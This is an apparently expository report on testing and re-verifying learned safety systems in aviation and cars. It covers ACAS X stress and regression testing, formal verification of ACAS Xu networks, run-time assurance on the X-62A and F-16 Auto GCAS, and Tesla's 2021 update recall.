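Near-collisions are so rare that random simulation mostly produces harmless encounters. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most probable failures. Probability matters because almost any system fails if the other pilot behaves strangely enough.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the search algorithm controlled the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following advice. Its score rose if it caused a near-collision, and fell further the wider the miss and the less probable the movements. The algorithm repeated each encounter 2,000 times, devoting more runs to promising sequences of movements.

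A search algorithm found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS X. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the algorithm then made the conflict worse, so 18 percent is not the system's failure rate. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that an encounter is safe.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so an instruction to climb that was correct when issued sent the aircraft towards the other one. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages from the others and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

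Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Two simulators, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline, start from the same encounter and use the same random numbers. The algorithm gets its highest reward when only the system under test fails.

The researchers used TCAS as the baseline for testing ACAS X, then reversed the roles. Each time, they searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring sequences from each encounter. Only ACAS X failed in 28 sequences, which came from 10 starting encounters, and only TCAS failed in 39, which came from 22. ACAS X was therefore safer overall but had introduced some regressions.

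One cause was that ACAS X tends to give advice later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In another regression, both aircraft turned towards each other and ACAS X gave its advice nine seconds before the near-collision. TCAS had warned earlier and resolved the conflict. All the regressions involved unusual manoeuvres, so they did not outweigh the general improvement, but they show where later warnings are a disadvantage.

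### Running both versions on the same encounters

Suppose engineers run an old and a new version of a collision-avoidance system on the same 10,000 encounters. The old version fails in 40 and the new one in 30. It might seem that the new version has fixed ten failures and changed nothing else, but the individual encounters could look like this:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
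| Old version succeeds | 9,948 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 22 | 18 |

The update fixed 22 failures and introduced 12 regressions, which are failures in encounters that the old version handled correctly. The net improvement is ten, but the regressions make up 40 percent of the new version's failures. If engineers had tested the two versions on separate sets of encounters, they would have seen only each version's total number of failures.

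Paired testing also reduces the effect of chance. With separate sets of encounters, one set might be harder, and the difference between 40 and 30 would have a standard error of about √(40 + 30) = 8.4. With paired encounters, only the 34 in which the two versions' results differ affect the comparison, and the standard error falls to √34 = 5.8.

Even so, the evidence that the new version is better is fairly weak. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about 12 percent of the time. Testing more encounters would help settle the question.

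The engineers should also check whether the 12 regressions have anything in common. If they are unrelated, the lower total may justify the update. If all 12 involve an aircraft climbing quickly after take-off, the update has moved risk onto a particular group of flights, and it may be better to correct the logic before releasing the update.

The simulation should give both versions the same sensor noise and the same unprompted movements by the other aircraft, at least until their advice differs. After that, the encounters develop differently, and some regressions may be due to chance. Repeating each of these encounters with 100 different sets of random numbers would distinguish a version that fails once from one that fails 90 times.

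### What zero failures can show

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which also gave the bound for JET's alarms. After 10,000 independent runs without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure per run is about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the probability is below one in a billion, engineers would need about three billion runs without a failure. They often use importance sampling instead, which generates more of the dangerous encounters and then gives each one less weight, but the rule of three does not apply to weighted results.

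Tests can easily lose their independence. Ten thousand runs made from slight variations of 100 encounters are closer to 100 tests than to 10,000. If engineers correct the logic after each failure and repeat the same encounters until all of them pass, the result shows mainly that they have corrected those failures, so they need new encounters for the final test.

The bound also holds only if the simulated encounters resemble real traffic. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs, or 1 percent, involve fast-climbing intruders. With only 100 runs, the failure rate in those encounters could be as high as 3 percent. If fast-climbing intruders make up 10 percent of real encounters, the overall failure rate could be about 30 in 10,000, ten times the original bound.

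This is a practical problem for unmanned aircraft. Zou and colleagues note that the encounter models used to test ACAS Xu came almost entirely from radar data on manned aircraft. Researchers have since built models for small drones and other new types, but Katz and colleagues say developers still have to rely on expert judgement where data are scarce.

### Networks trained to replace the tables

ACAS Xu's tables are large, so researchers trained neural networks that approximate them using far less memory. These networks are a prototype and have become a standard benchmark for verification tools. ACAS Xa uses the optimised tables, not these networks.

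The benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. According to *NeuroDiff* (2020), each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, or about 13,000 parameters. The inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

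The outputs are scores for five options, and the system selects the option with the lowest score. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) lists the options as clear of conflict (no action) and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

Replacing a table with a network needs checking too, because the network can match the table closely on average and still give different advice near the boundary between two options. Researchers therefore wrote down ten properties that the networks should satisfy.

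In one test used by *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), the network must never choose "clear of conflict" within a specified range of inputs. If X is that range and y stands for a score, the property is

for every x in X: y(clear) > min[y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)]

The input set X might contain, for example, every situation in which the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers cannot test each of these inputs because there are infinitely many.

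### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier calculates bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. The networks consist of additions, multiplications and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Given the range of a unit's inputs, the verifier can calculate a range for that unit's output and continue layer by layer.

A miniature example has one input, x, between 0 and 2, and two hidden units:

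a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1)

Let d be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for "strong left", and suppose the network calculates

d = 0.5 + a − b

If d is always positive, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Over the whole range of x, a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. The lowest value of d these bounds allow is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the verifier cannot prove the property. But a and b both depend on x, and no value of x gives the smallest a and the largest b together.

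The verifier therefore splits the range in two. For x between 0 and 1, b is zero, so d is at least 0.5. For x between 1 and 2, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so d is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover every input, so this proves the property.

Verifiers divide the problem into cases, either by five-dimensional input range or by whether a ReLU unit is active. With 300 such units, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that searches these cases for a counterexample and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. If a complete search finds none, the property holds.

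*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found networks that violate three of the ten desired properties, in some cases almost immediately. A result of "false" for a property does not show whether the violations cover most of the range or a tiny part of it.

The 2026 method instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. On the ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of a competing tool, ProbStar, with similar running times, while a third method timed out on every test. Engineers could use such bounds to compare two versions of a network. If the old network's violation probability is between 1.0 and 1.2 percent and the new one's is between 0.6 and 0.8 percent, the new network is less likely to violate that property under the assumed distribution of inputs.

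Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also undermine a proof. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) avoids this problem by rounding the inputs to a finite grid before the network receives them, then checking every grid point on the software or hardware that will run the network. This is feasible because the network has only five inputs, but it would not be for a camera image, which has far too many.

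### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies only to one exact set of weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its signals. Retraining changes the weights, and so does compressing the network to save memory. The safest response is to repeat the verification, but this may take a long time with a slow verifier and 45 networks.

Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof. In the miniature example, suppose retraining changes the formula to

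d = 0.5 + a − 1.4b

The old split still works. The lower half is unaffected because b is zero there, and in the upper half d is at least 0.5 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.1. If the new weight were 1.6 instead, the bound in the upper half would be −0.1, and the verifier would have to split that half again. Splitting it at x = 1.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.4, which completes the proof. The verifier saves time because it reuses the first split.

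*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes IVAN, a tool that stores how the earlier proof divided the problem and uses this to guide the new proof. IVAN was up to 43 times faster than starting again, but its geometric mean speedup across the tests was only 2.4 times. For ACAS Xu networks with input splitting, the mean speedup was 3.8 times.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tested another tool, DeepInc, on five of the 45 networks. The researchers changed the weights in all or part of the network by 0.1 to 5 percent, and DeepInc kept its speed advantage across that range.

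*MUC-G4* (2025) re-verifies networks after compression. It stores small sets of constraints that cannot all be true together, each of which rules out a group of possible counterexamples. If a set remains contradictory with the new weights, that part of the proof still holds. On average, it was about 14.1 times faster than an ordinary solver on ACAS Xu networks with weights rounded to lower precision, and about 9.2 times faster on networks with some weights removed.

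These speed-ups come from different baselines and tests, so they do not show which tool is best. They also concern fairly small changes. Retraining a network on a new ACAS X table could change the weights by far more than 5 percent, and the old proof might then help little.

Differential verification instead bounds how far the new outputs can differ from the old ones. *ReluDiff* (2020) takes an old network f, a new network f′, a range of inputs X and a small tolerance ε, and checks whether

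|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

If every score moves by less than ε, the gap between two scores shrinks by less than 2ε, so a property that held in the old network with a margin of at least 2ε still holds in the new one. *NeuroDiff* builds on the same software and uses finer approximations to handle harder cases.

In the miniature example, changing the weight on b from 1 to 1.4 alters d by at most 0.4. The old margin was 0.5, so the property still holds. Changing the weight to 1.6 could alter d by 0.6, which exceeds that margin, so the comparison is inconclusive, although splitting the range showed that the property holds here too. The method is most useful for compression, where the new network should behave like the old one. It is less useful after retraining to correct bad advice, because the engineers may have wanted a large difference.

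All these methods verify a network against a property, but none validates the property itself. If the developers change the costs because a new aircraft turns more slowly, a property about when to start a turn may need to cover a wider range of inputs.

### Why a proved network can still be part of an unsafe encounter

The "clear of conflict" property covers a single decision. It rules out inaction in the specified situations but does not establish that the turn is in the right direction, early enough or strong enough. A network that always turned towards the intruder could satisfy it.

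A whole encounter also involves the pilot or autopilot, the sensors and the other aircraft. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, near-collisions occurred with noiseless sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay. Real pilots are less predictable, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer if pilots deviate from the response developers assumed when optimising the logic.

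In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS worked as intended in that accident, and they cite it as evidence of the need for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

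A verifier has to follow an encounter step by step to prove that it ends safely. It takes all the possible starting positions, bounds the advice the network could give, calculates every position the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeats. The previous advisory also determines which of the 45 networks is used next. Small errors in the bounds build up. If they widened the range of positions by 10 percent each second, the range would be about 45 times as wide after 40 seconds, and the verifier could report a collision that could not actually happen.

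Engineers can also prove which manoeuvres are safe and compare the system's advice with them. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues developed a formally verified test for sequences of vertical manoeuvres and used it to evaluate the final version of ACAS X independently. Because the test does not depend on how the system calculates its advice, engineers can apply it again after changing a cost, a table or a network. They would have to re-examine the test if the aircraft could no longer climb or accelerate as the test assumes.

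## X-62A test aircraft: updating learned controllers behind a safety layer

Engineers must repeat at least part of an ACAS Xu network's proof each time they retrain it. The US Air Force took a different approach with the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that learned controllers have flown in mock air combat. Nobody had proved these controllers safe, and engineers revised them between flights, often overnight. For safety, the engineers relied on a separate protection system from the 1990s, which they left unchanged.

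A protection system tested with one controller can remain valid for the next if the threshold at which it acts allows for every command a controller could give. If engineers tuned that threshold to how the old controller flew, the system may act too late after the controller is retrained.

### From simulator to aircraft

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat aircraft that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used for more than two decades to test flight control systems. A 2022 upgrade let it take commands from learned controllers and imitate the handling of other aircraft. Calspan, which supplied the new simulation software, says the software runs alongside the original flight control computer.

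The controllers came mainly from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. ACE began with simulated dogfights between programs from competing teams. Developers trained at least some of these programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries manoeuvres in simulation and adjusts its parameters to increase a score. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entry that learned separate policies for different parts of a fight and switched between them.

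Learned controllers first flew the real aircraft in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and a programme of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers could replace one programme's controller with the other's in minutes. The laboratory's team could fly a controller, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An official on that team credited the aircraft's safety system for this speed. Learned controllers flew for more than 17 hours that month, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023).

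One developer, Shield AI, tested its controllers in simulation and then with aircraft hardware connected before flying them, but flight still exposed problems. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that pilots found its controller too aggressive when it closed in to use the gun. They suggested a rule relating closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. According to the company, the revised controller flew more precisely and safely in later tests. Retraining made this controller less aggressive, but a different training score could have made it more aggressive.

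ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over these flights. The number of lines is a poor measure of how differently the aircraft flew, because changing one number in a training score can alter a controller's behaviour more than rewriting a thousand lines of code.

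In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a conventionally piloted F-16. Aerospace America reported that the two aircraft came within 610 metres of each other in nose-to-nose manoeuvres. Engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the X-62A was taxiing or airborne. They also swapped between controllers from three companies and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Programme managers said the two pilots on board never had to take over during these trials.

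Pilots did not touch the controls in 2024 either, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat, according to the 310th Space Wing. But DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have published how often the automatic protection intervened over all 21 flights. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the controllers rarely approached a limit or the protection repeatedly kept them from exceeding one.

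### The protection that stayed the same

The X-62A's automatic protection is a set of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the Air Force first proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged in the 2022 upgrade.

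Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot for ACE. He told The Air Current that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better." A limit therefore has to leave room for the situation to worsen somewhat after the trip. Gray said none of the flight tests had carried more risk than normal F-16 flying.

| Part of the aircraft | What happened to it during ACE |
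|---|---|
| Learned controller | Engineers revised it between flights and swapped it for others |
| Software connecting it to the aircraft | The Air Force installed it in the 2022 upgrade |
| Original flight control computer | It stayed in place |
| Safety trips | Engineers left them unchanged |
| Safety pilot | One was on board and able to take over |

The safety trips have the advantage of predating the ACE controllers, so engineers could not have tuned them to those controllers' behavior. They were also used for years with other experimental control systems. This is encouraging evidence, but it does not establish that each of the 200 limits would trigger a trip early enough for any possible command.

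### How run-time assurance works

The safety trips are an example of run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor and backup controller can take over from a controller that engineers have not verified. On the X-62A, the backup stabilises the aircraft and then hands control to a person, though on other systems it may fly the whole recovery itself.

The monitor needs to check whether the system can still avoid a limit, as well as whether it has reached one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

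The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines this as the states from which a particular backup can reach a known safe region within a fixed time, without breaking a limit on the way. For a car, the safe region might be every position where it is stopped on the road. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its safe region might be level flight, or a circle it can keep flying, well above the ground.

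In one common design, the protection repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The monitor measures the current state, such as height, speed and attitude, and reads the controller's next command.
2. It calculates where that command would take the aircraft by the next check.
3. It simulates the backup from that point to see whether the aircraft would reach the safe region.
4. If the backup would succeed, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

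Suppose the aircraft starts in the recoverable set. If a command passes the test, the aircraft will still be in the set at the next check. If a command fails, the backup starts from the current state, which the previous check found to be recoverable. This argument does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so it holds for a person, an old network or a retrained one.

Some monitors cannot see a command in advance, or the controller may change the command before the next check. The monitor then has to allow for the worst command. If R is the recoverable set, the condition is

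for every state in which the controller may keep control, and every command it could give until the next check: the aircraft stays within its limits and is still in R at that check

In other words, the backup can still recover no matter what the controller does before the next check. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. They add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in its main controller.

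### A threshold that worked only for the old controller

The following example is invented. An aircraft is descending towards flat ground at speed v. Its protection takes t seconds to act, then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a constant rate a until it stops descending. The height it needs is

recovery height = vt + v²/(2a)

In this example, t is 0.5 seconds and a is 20 metres per second squared (m/s²). The old controller never descended faster than 50 metres per second (m/s), and engineers set the protection to act at a fixed height of 100 metres.

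| Descent rate | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Total | With the 100 m threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 62.5 m | 87.5 m | Recovers with 12.5 m to spare |
| 54 m/s | 27 m | 72.9 m | 99.9 m | Only just recovers |
| 80 m/s | 40 m | 160 m | 200 m | Hits the ground |

Engineers could test the old controller in a thousand dives and see the protection succeed every time. If they then retrained the controller with a score that rewards speed, and it began descending at 80 m/s, the protection would act 100 metres too late, even though the aircraft, threshold and backup had not changed. The aircraft would hit the ground while still descending at about 63 m/s.

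Retraining has taken the aircraft into states that the old controller avoided. The aircraft itself is unchanged, whereas at JET the new wall changed the machine that produced the predictor's inputs.

A threshold calculated from the current descent rate would still work. The protection would act at 87.5 metres when the aircraft is descending at 50 m/s, and at 200 metres when it is descending at 80 m/s. A fixed threshold could also be safe, but it would have to cover the fastest possible descent. If that were 150 m/s, the threshold would be 637.5 metres, and the protection would interrupt a 50 m/s descent 550 metres higher than necessary.

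The calculation assumes accurate measurements, continuous checking and a backup that can always provide 20 m/s². It also assumes that the descent rate stays constant until the pull-up begins, but a controller can change that rate.

Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the controller can increase the descent rate by 20 m/s². Just after a check at 80 m/s, the controller begins to steepen the dive. By the next check, the aircraft is descending at 82 m/s and has lost 8.1 metres. It needs another 209.1 metres to recover, so the threshold at 80 m/s has to be about 217 metres. If the descent rate keeps increasing during the half-second delay, the threshold has to be about 263 metres.

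The extra 63 metres depend on how quickly the aircraft can steepen its dive, which engineers can measure or restrict with a separate limit on commands. Because this margin does not depend on what any particular controller usually does, the threshold remains valid after retraining, as long as the aircraft's capabilities and the other assumptions stay the same.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

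Ordinary F-16s use a form of run-time assurance in which a human pilot is the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts whether a recovery manoeuvre would clear the terrain. When it would soon be too late to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times for him to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

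*Point Of Recovery*, in Airman Magazine, ranks preventing collisions third among the system's priorities. First, the system must not do harm, for example by causing a loss of control or exceeding the limits of the pilot or aircraft. Second, it must not interfere with normal flying, including low-level missions and close formation.

The design paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. During development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then have no protection.

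In 1995, researchers studied which automatic recoveries pilots would consider a nuisance by having them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The researchers measured the time available, or how much longer a pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

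The designers chose an even later point, between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At a descent rate of 100 m/s, this leaves about 25 to 80 metres of height to spare, compared with 150 metres at the 1.5-second limit. Acting this late makes needless recoveries rare but leaves less room for errors in the terrain data or the predicted recovery. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying.

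A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep counted three nuisance activations in 1,000 flight hours in his squadron. He said the system would activate on strafing passes flown too slow and shallow or too fast and steep, but not on passes flown as prescribed. This is one person's account, but it shows how flying technique affects the rate of nuisance activations.

The 1.5-second criterion came from people's comfort near the ground, which is a problem if a learned controller replaces the pilot. A network might routinely pull up safely with only half a second available. Auto GCAS would still protect against collisions, but it would also interrupt manoeuvres that the network was about to complete, so its nuisance rate might no longer be low.

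### A filter that gradually takes control

Switching between controllers can be abrupt. In September 2024, researchers tested a smoother protection system called Guardrails on the X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights, in which a human pilot was the main controller.

Guardrails simulates its backup, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin h to any limit along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

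command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup gains significant influence as the margin shrinks. With a margin of 100 metres and β equal to 0.01 per metre, the backup's weight λ is about 0.37. If the pilot commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, the aircraft receives a command of about 0.87 g. When the margin reaches zero, the backup has full control.

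The researchers set an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly through both. The aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed out of a forbidden area when the pilot repeatedly turned towards it, including in some tests where Guardrails was also enforcing an altitude floor and load limits.

An artificial floor high above the ground is a good way to test a protection, because a failure does not cause a crash. Test engineers did not have this option on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft that learned controllers first flew in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that the engineers could not easily change the altitude and speed limits at which the aircraft disconnected its learned controller, so they would have had to fly to the real limits to test the disconnection in flight.

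The Guardrails paper reports success on all 14 tests, although the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software kept its own commands within the limits, but the mathematical guarantee applied to its model of how the aircraft responds, which was too simple to predict the overshoot.

There were also only fourteen tests. Even if they had been independent samples of normal use, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent. The pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits, which made the tests more demanding than normal flying, but some learned controllers might be more demanding still. For instance, a network could alternate its commands faster than a person can move a stick.

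The flights support the claim that a protection system can withstand deliberately unsafe commands. They did not include a comparison of a controller before and after retraining, and they do not show how often the protection system would interrupt a new network or whether the two would work well together.

### What to test again after retraining

A protection that still meets the recovery condition can make a retrained controller useless. In the invented example, suppose the new controller can pull up at 40 m/s² with no delay. From 80 m/s, it needs only 80 metres to recover, so it is set to start its pull-up at 120 metres. The protection's trigger is based on its own slower recovery, so it takes over at 200 metres on every dive. The engineers have to measure this nuisance rate again because they cannot predict it from the old controller's flights.

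Making the protection act later also requires checking that the recovery is still acceptable. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that, besides avoiding nuisances, the recovery must not injure the pilot or overload the aircraft, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

#### Repeated switching

A protection system may return control as soon as the immediate danger has passed. The new controller can then put the aircraft into another dive and trigger another recovery, so the aircraft may cross the threshold repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators. Guardrails reduced abrupt changes by blending the commands, but the aircraft still oscillated mildly when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit.

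One solution is to keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The X-62A's safety trips go further and give control to the safety pilot, so a learned controller cannot immediately repeat the same mistake. Handing control to a pilot is safer for testing but would be impractical on an uncrewed aircraft that had to finish its mission.

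Limiting each command separately may not prevent oscillation. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's limiters kept each command within a fixed range but did not account for earlier commands. A controller could alternate between permitted commands and produce growing oscillations, or combine two individually permitted commands in an unsafe way. Engineers therefore need to test sequences and combinations of commands from the new controller, even if every command is within its limits.

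#### The model of the backup

The calculated recoverable set is only as accurate as the model of the aircraft. If the backup in the invented example can slow the descent at only 15 m/s², stopping a descent at 80 m/s takes about 253 metres. A protection system that assumes 20 m/s² would act at 200 metres, which is too late. The old controller may never have reached the conditions in which the model is wrong.

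Low airspeed is one such condition. A wing's maximum lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so a wing that can produce 5 g at 300 knots can produce only 1.25 g at 150 knots. Supporting the aircraft's weight takes 1 g, which leaves 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², to stop a descent. From a descent rate of 50 m/s, the pull-up alone would take 500 metres, compared with 62.5 metres in the original example.

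A retrained controller might learn to fight at low speeds and high angles of attack because this lets it turn more tightly. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when the aircraft is too slow or its angle of attack is too high. A controller that spent more time in those conditions would spend more time unprotected, even though Auto GCAS had not changed.

The limits also have to cover the right hazards. Singletary and colleagues observed rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggested adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. Guardrails enforced limits on load, altitude and position, so an aircraft could satisfy all of them while getting dangerously slow. After retraining, engineers should look for new hazards as well as failures of the existing limits.

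#### Learning to rely on the protection

Engineers sometimes leave the protection switched on during training to prevent crashes. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as one of two main approaches to safe reinforcement learning. But if the protection corrects every dangerous command, the controller may learn that such commands have no bad consequences.

Suppose a fast dive earns 10 points and a slower one earns 6. Without protection, the fast dive has a 5 percent chance of a crash, which costs 1,000 points. Its expected score is then

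10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40

Without protection, the controller learns to choose the slower dive. With a protection that prevents every crash in training, the fast dive earns the full 10 points and becomes the better choice. Engineers can correct this by subtracting points each time the protection intervenes. With a 100-point penalty, the fast dive earns 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average, and the slower dive is again better.

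Relying on the backup more often makes the whole system less safe, because no real backup works every time. If an old controller triggers the backup once in 1,000 flights and the backup fails once in 1,000 activations, there is one failure per million flights. With an equally reliable backup, a retrained controller that triggers it once in 20 flights would cause one failure per 20,000 flights, 50 times as many.

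Engineers can detect this by comparing how often the protection intervenes for the old and new controllers in the same simulated situations. They can also test the new controller in the simulator with the protection switched off. On the XQ-58A, developers trained the controllers to stay within the limits by themselves, and treated the automatic limits, the remote pilot and the test procedures as further layers of protection.

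A safety pilot can act as an extra layer only if the pilot can tell whether the learned controller is flying the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas found that the XQ-58A's remote pilot had no direct indication of what the learned controller was doing. The display could show that autonomy mode was on when the controller was not in command. They recommended an unambiguous indication of the controller's status.

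### Changing the aircraft as well

Once the safety trips were in place, the X-62A's engineers could revise controllers quickly. In more recent trials of a missile-evasion controller, they tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field, according to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (The Aviationist, 2026).

Adding new equipment took longer. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real-world sensors in such tests. In April 2026, a learned controller used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet, completing 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Integrating the controllers and testing them on the ground took three months, which the company presented as fast.

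That month, the Air Force also put another company's controller on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within user-set limits. This comes close to testing a protection system with a changed controller. But *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, EIN Presswire's copy of the announcement, does not report how often the rules intervened or compare the new controller with an earlier one.

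The next phase of the upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and network connections. The Air Force Materiel Command cites the aircraft's 30 years of onboard safety protections as a reason to use it for such work. That record is most relevant when only the controller changes. New equipment could alter the aircraft's weight, its balance or the data its protections receive, so engineers would need to check whether the old limits still apply.

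The Air Force has also modified other F-16s for learned controllers under the VENOM programme. Piloted flights and autonomy tests had begun by July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). A controller may transfer from the X-62A to these aircraft with little retraining, but its safety would depend on the limits and backup fitted to each one.

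## Rules for updating learned systems after approval

The X-62A's engineers could replace a controller overnight because they had a test aircraft with a safety pilot on board. Carmakers can also release software overnight, but to thousands of customers at once. In October 2021, a Tesla update made some cars give false collision warnings and brake by themselves.

No regulator had to approve that update. Medical devices and aircraft generally need approval before sale, so their regulators have to decide how much a manufacturer may retrain a learned system before seeking approval again.

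### Tesla's 2021 recall

Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent release 2021.36.5.2 to owners with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The next morning, customers began reporting false warnings and braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes the response. The company cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers had reproduced the fault and written a correction. They tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning.

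The update broke communication between two computer chips when a car woke from a mode in which one chip sleeps. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and could output a negative speed for other vehicles.

An invented example shows why this could trigger the brakes. Emergency braking systems commonly use

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If two cars are 40 metres apart and both travelling in the same direction at 30 metres per second (m/s), the closing speed is zero and they are not about to collide. If the rear car's software wrongly detects the front car as driving towards it at 5 m/s, it calculates a closing speed of 35 m/s and a time to collision of 1.1 seconds.

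Tesla traced the networks' wrong speeds to a fault in the communication between the chips, and the corrected release restored that communication. The recall shows that a network can give bad outputs after an update that affects only how it runs. It is not an example of failed retraining, since Tesla mentioned none.

Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. It first counted 11,704 affected cars and later raised this to 11,728, or about one report per 300 cars. If each report came from a different car, 100 test cars used in the same way for the same two days would have had a 28 percent chance of producing at least one report. A test that always began with the computer fully awake might never have exposed the fault. The filing does not describe Tesla's tests before the release.

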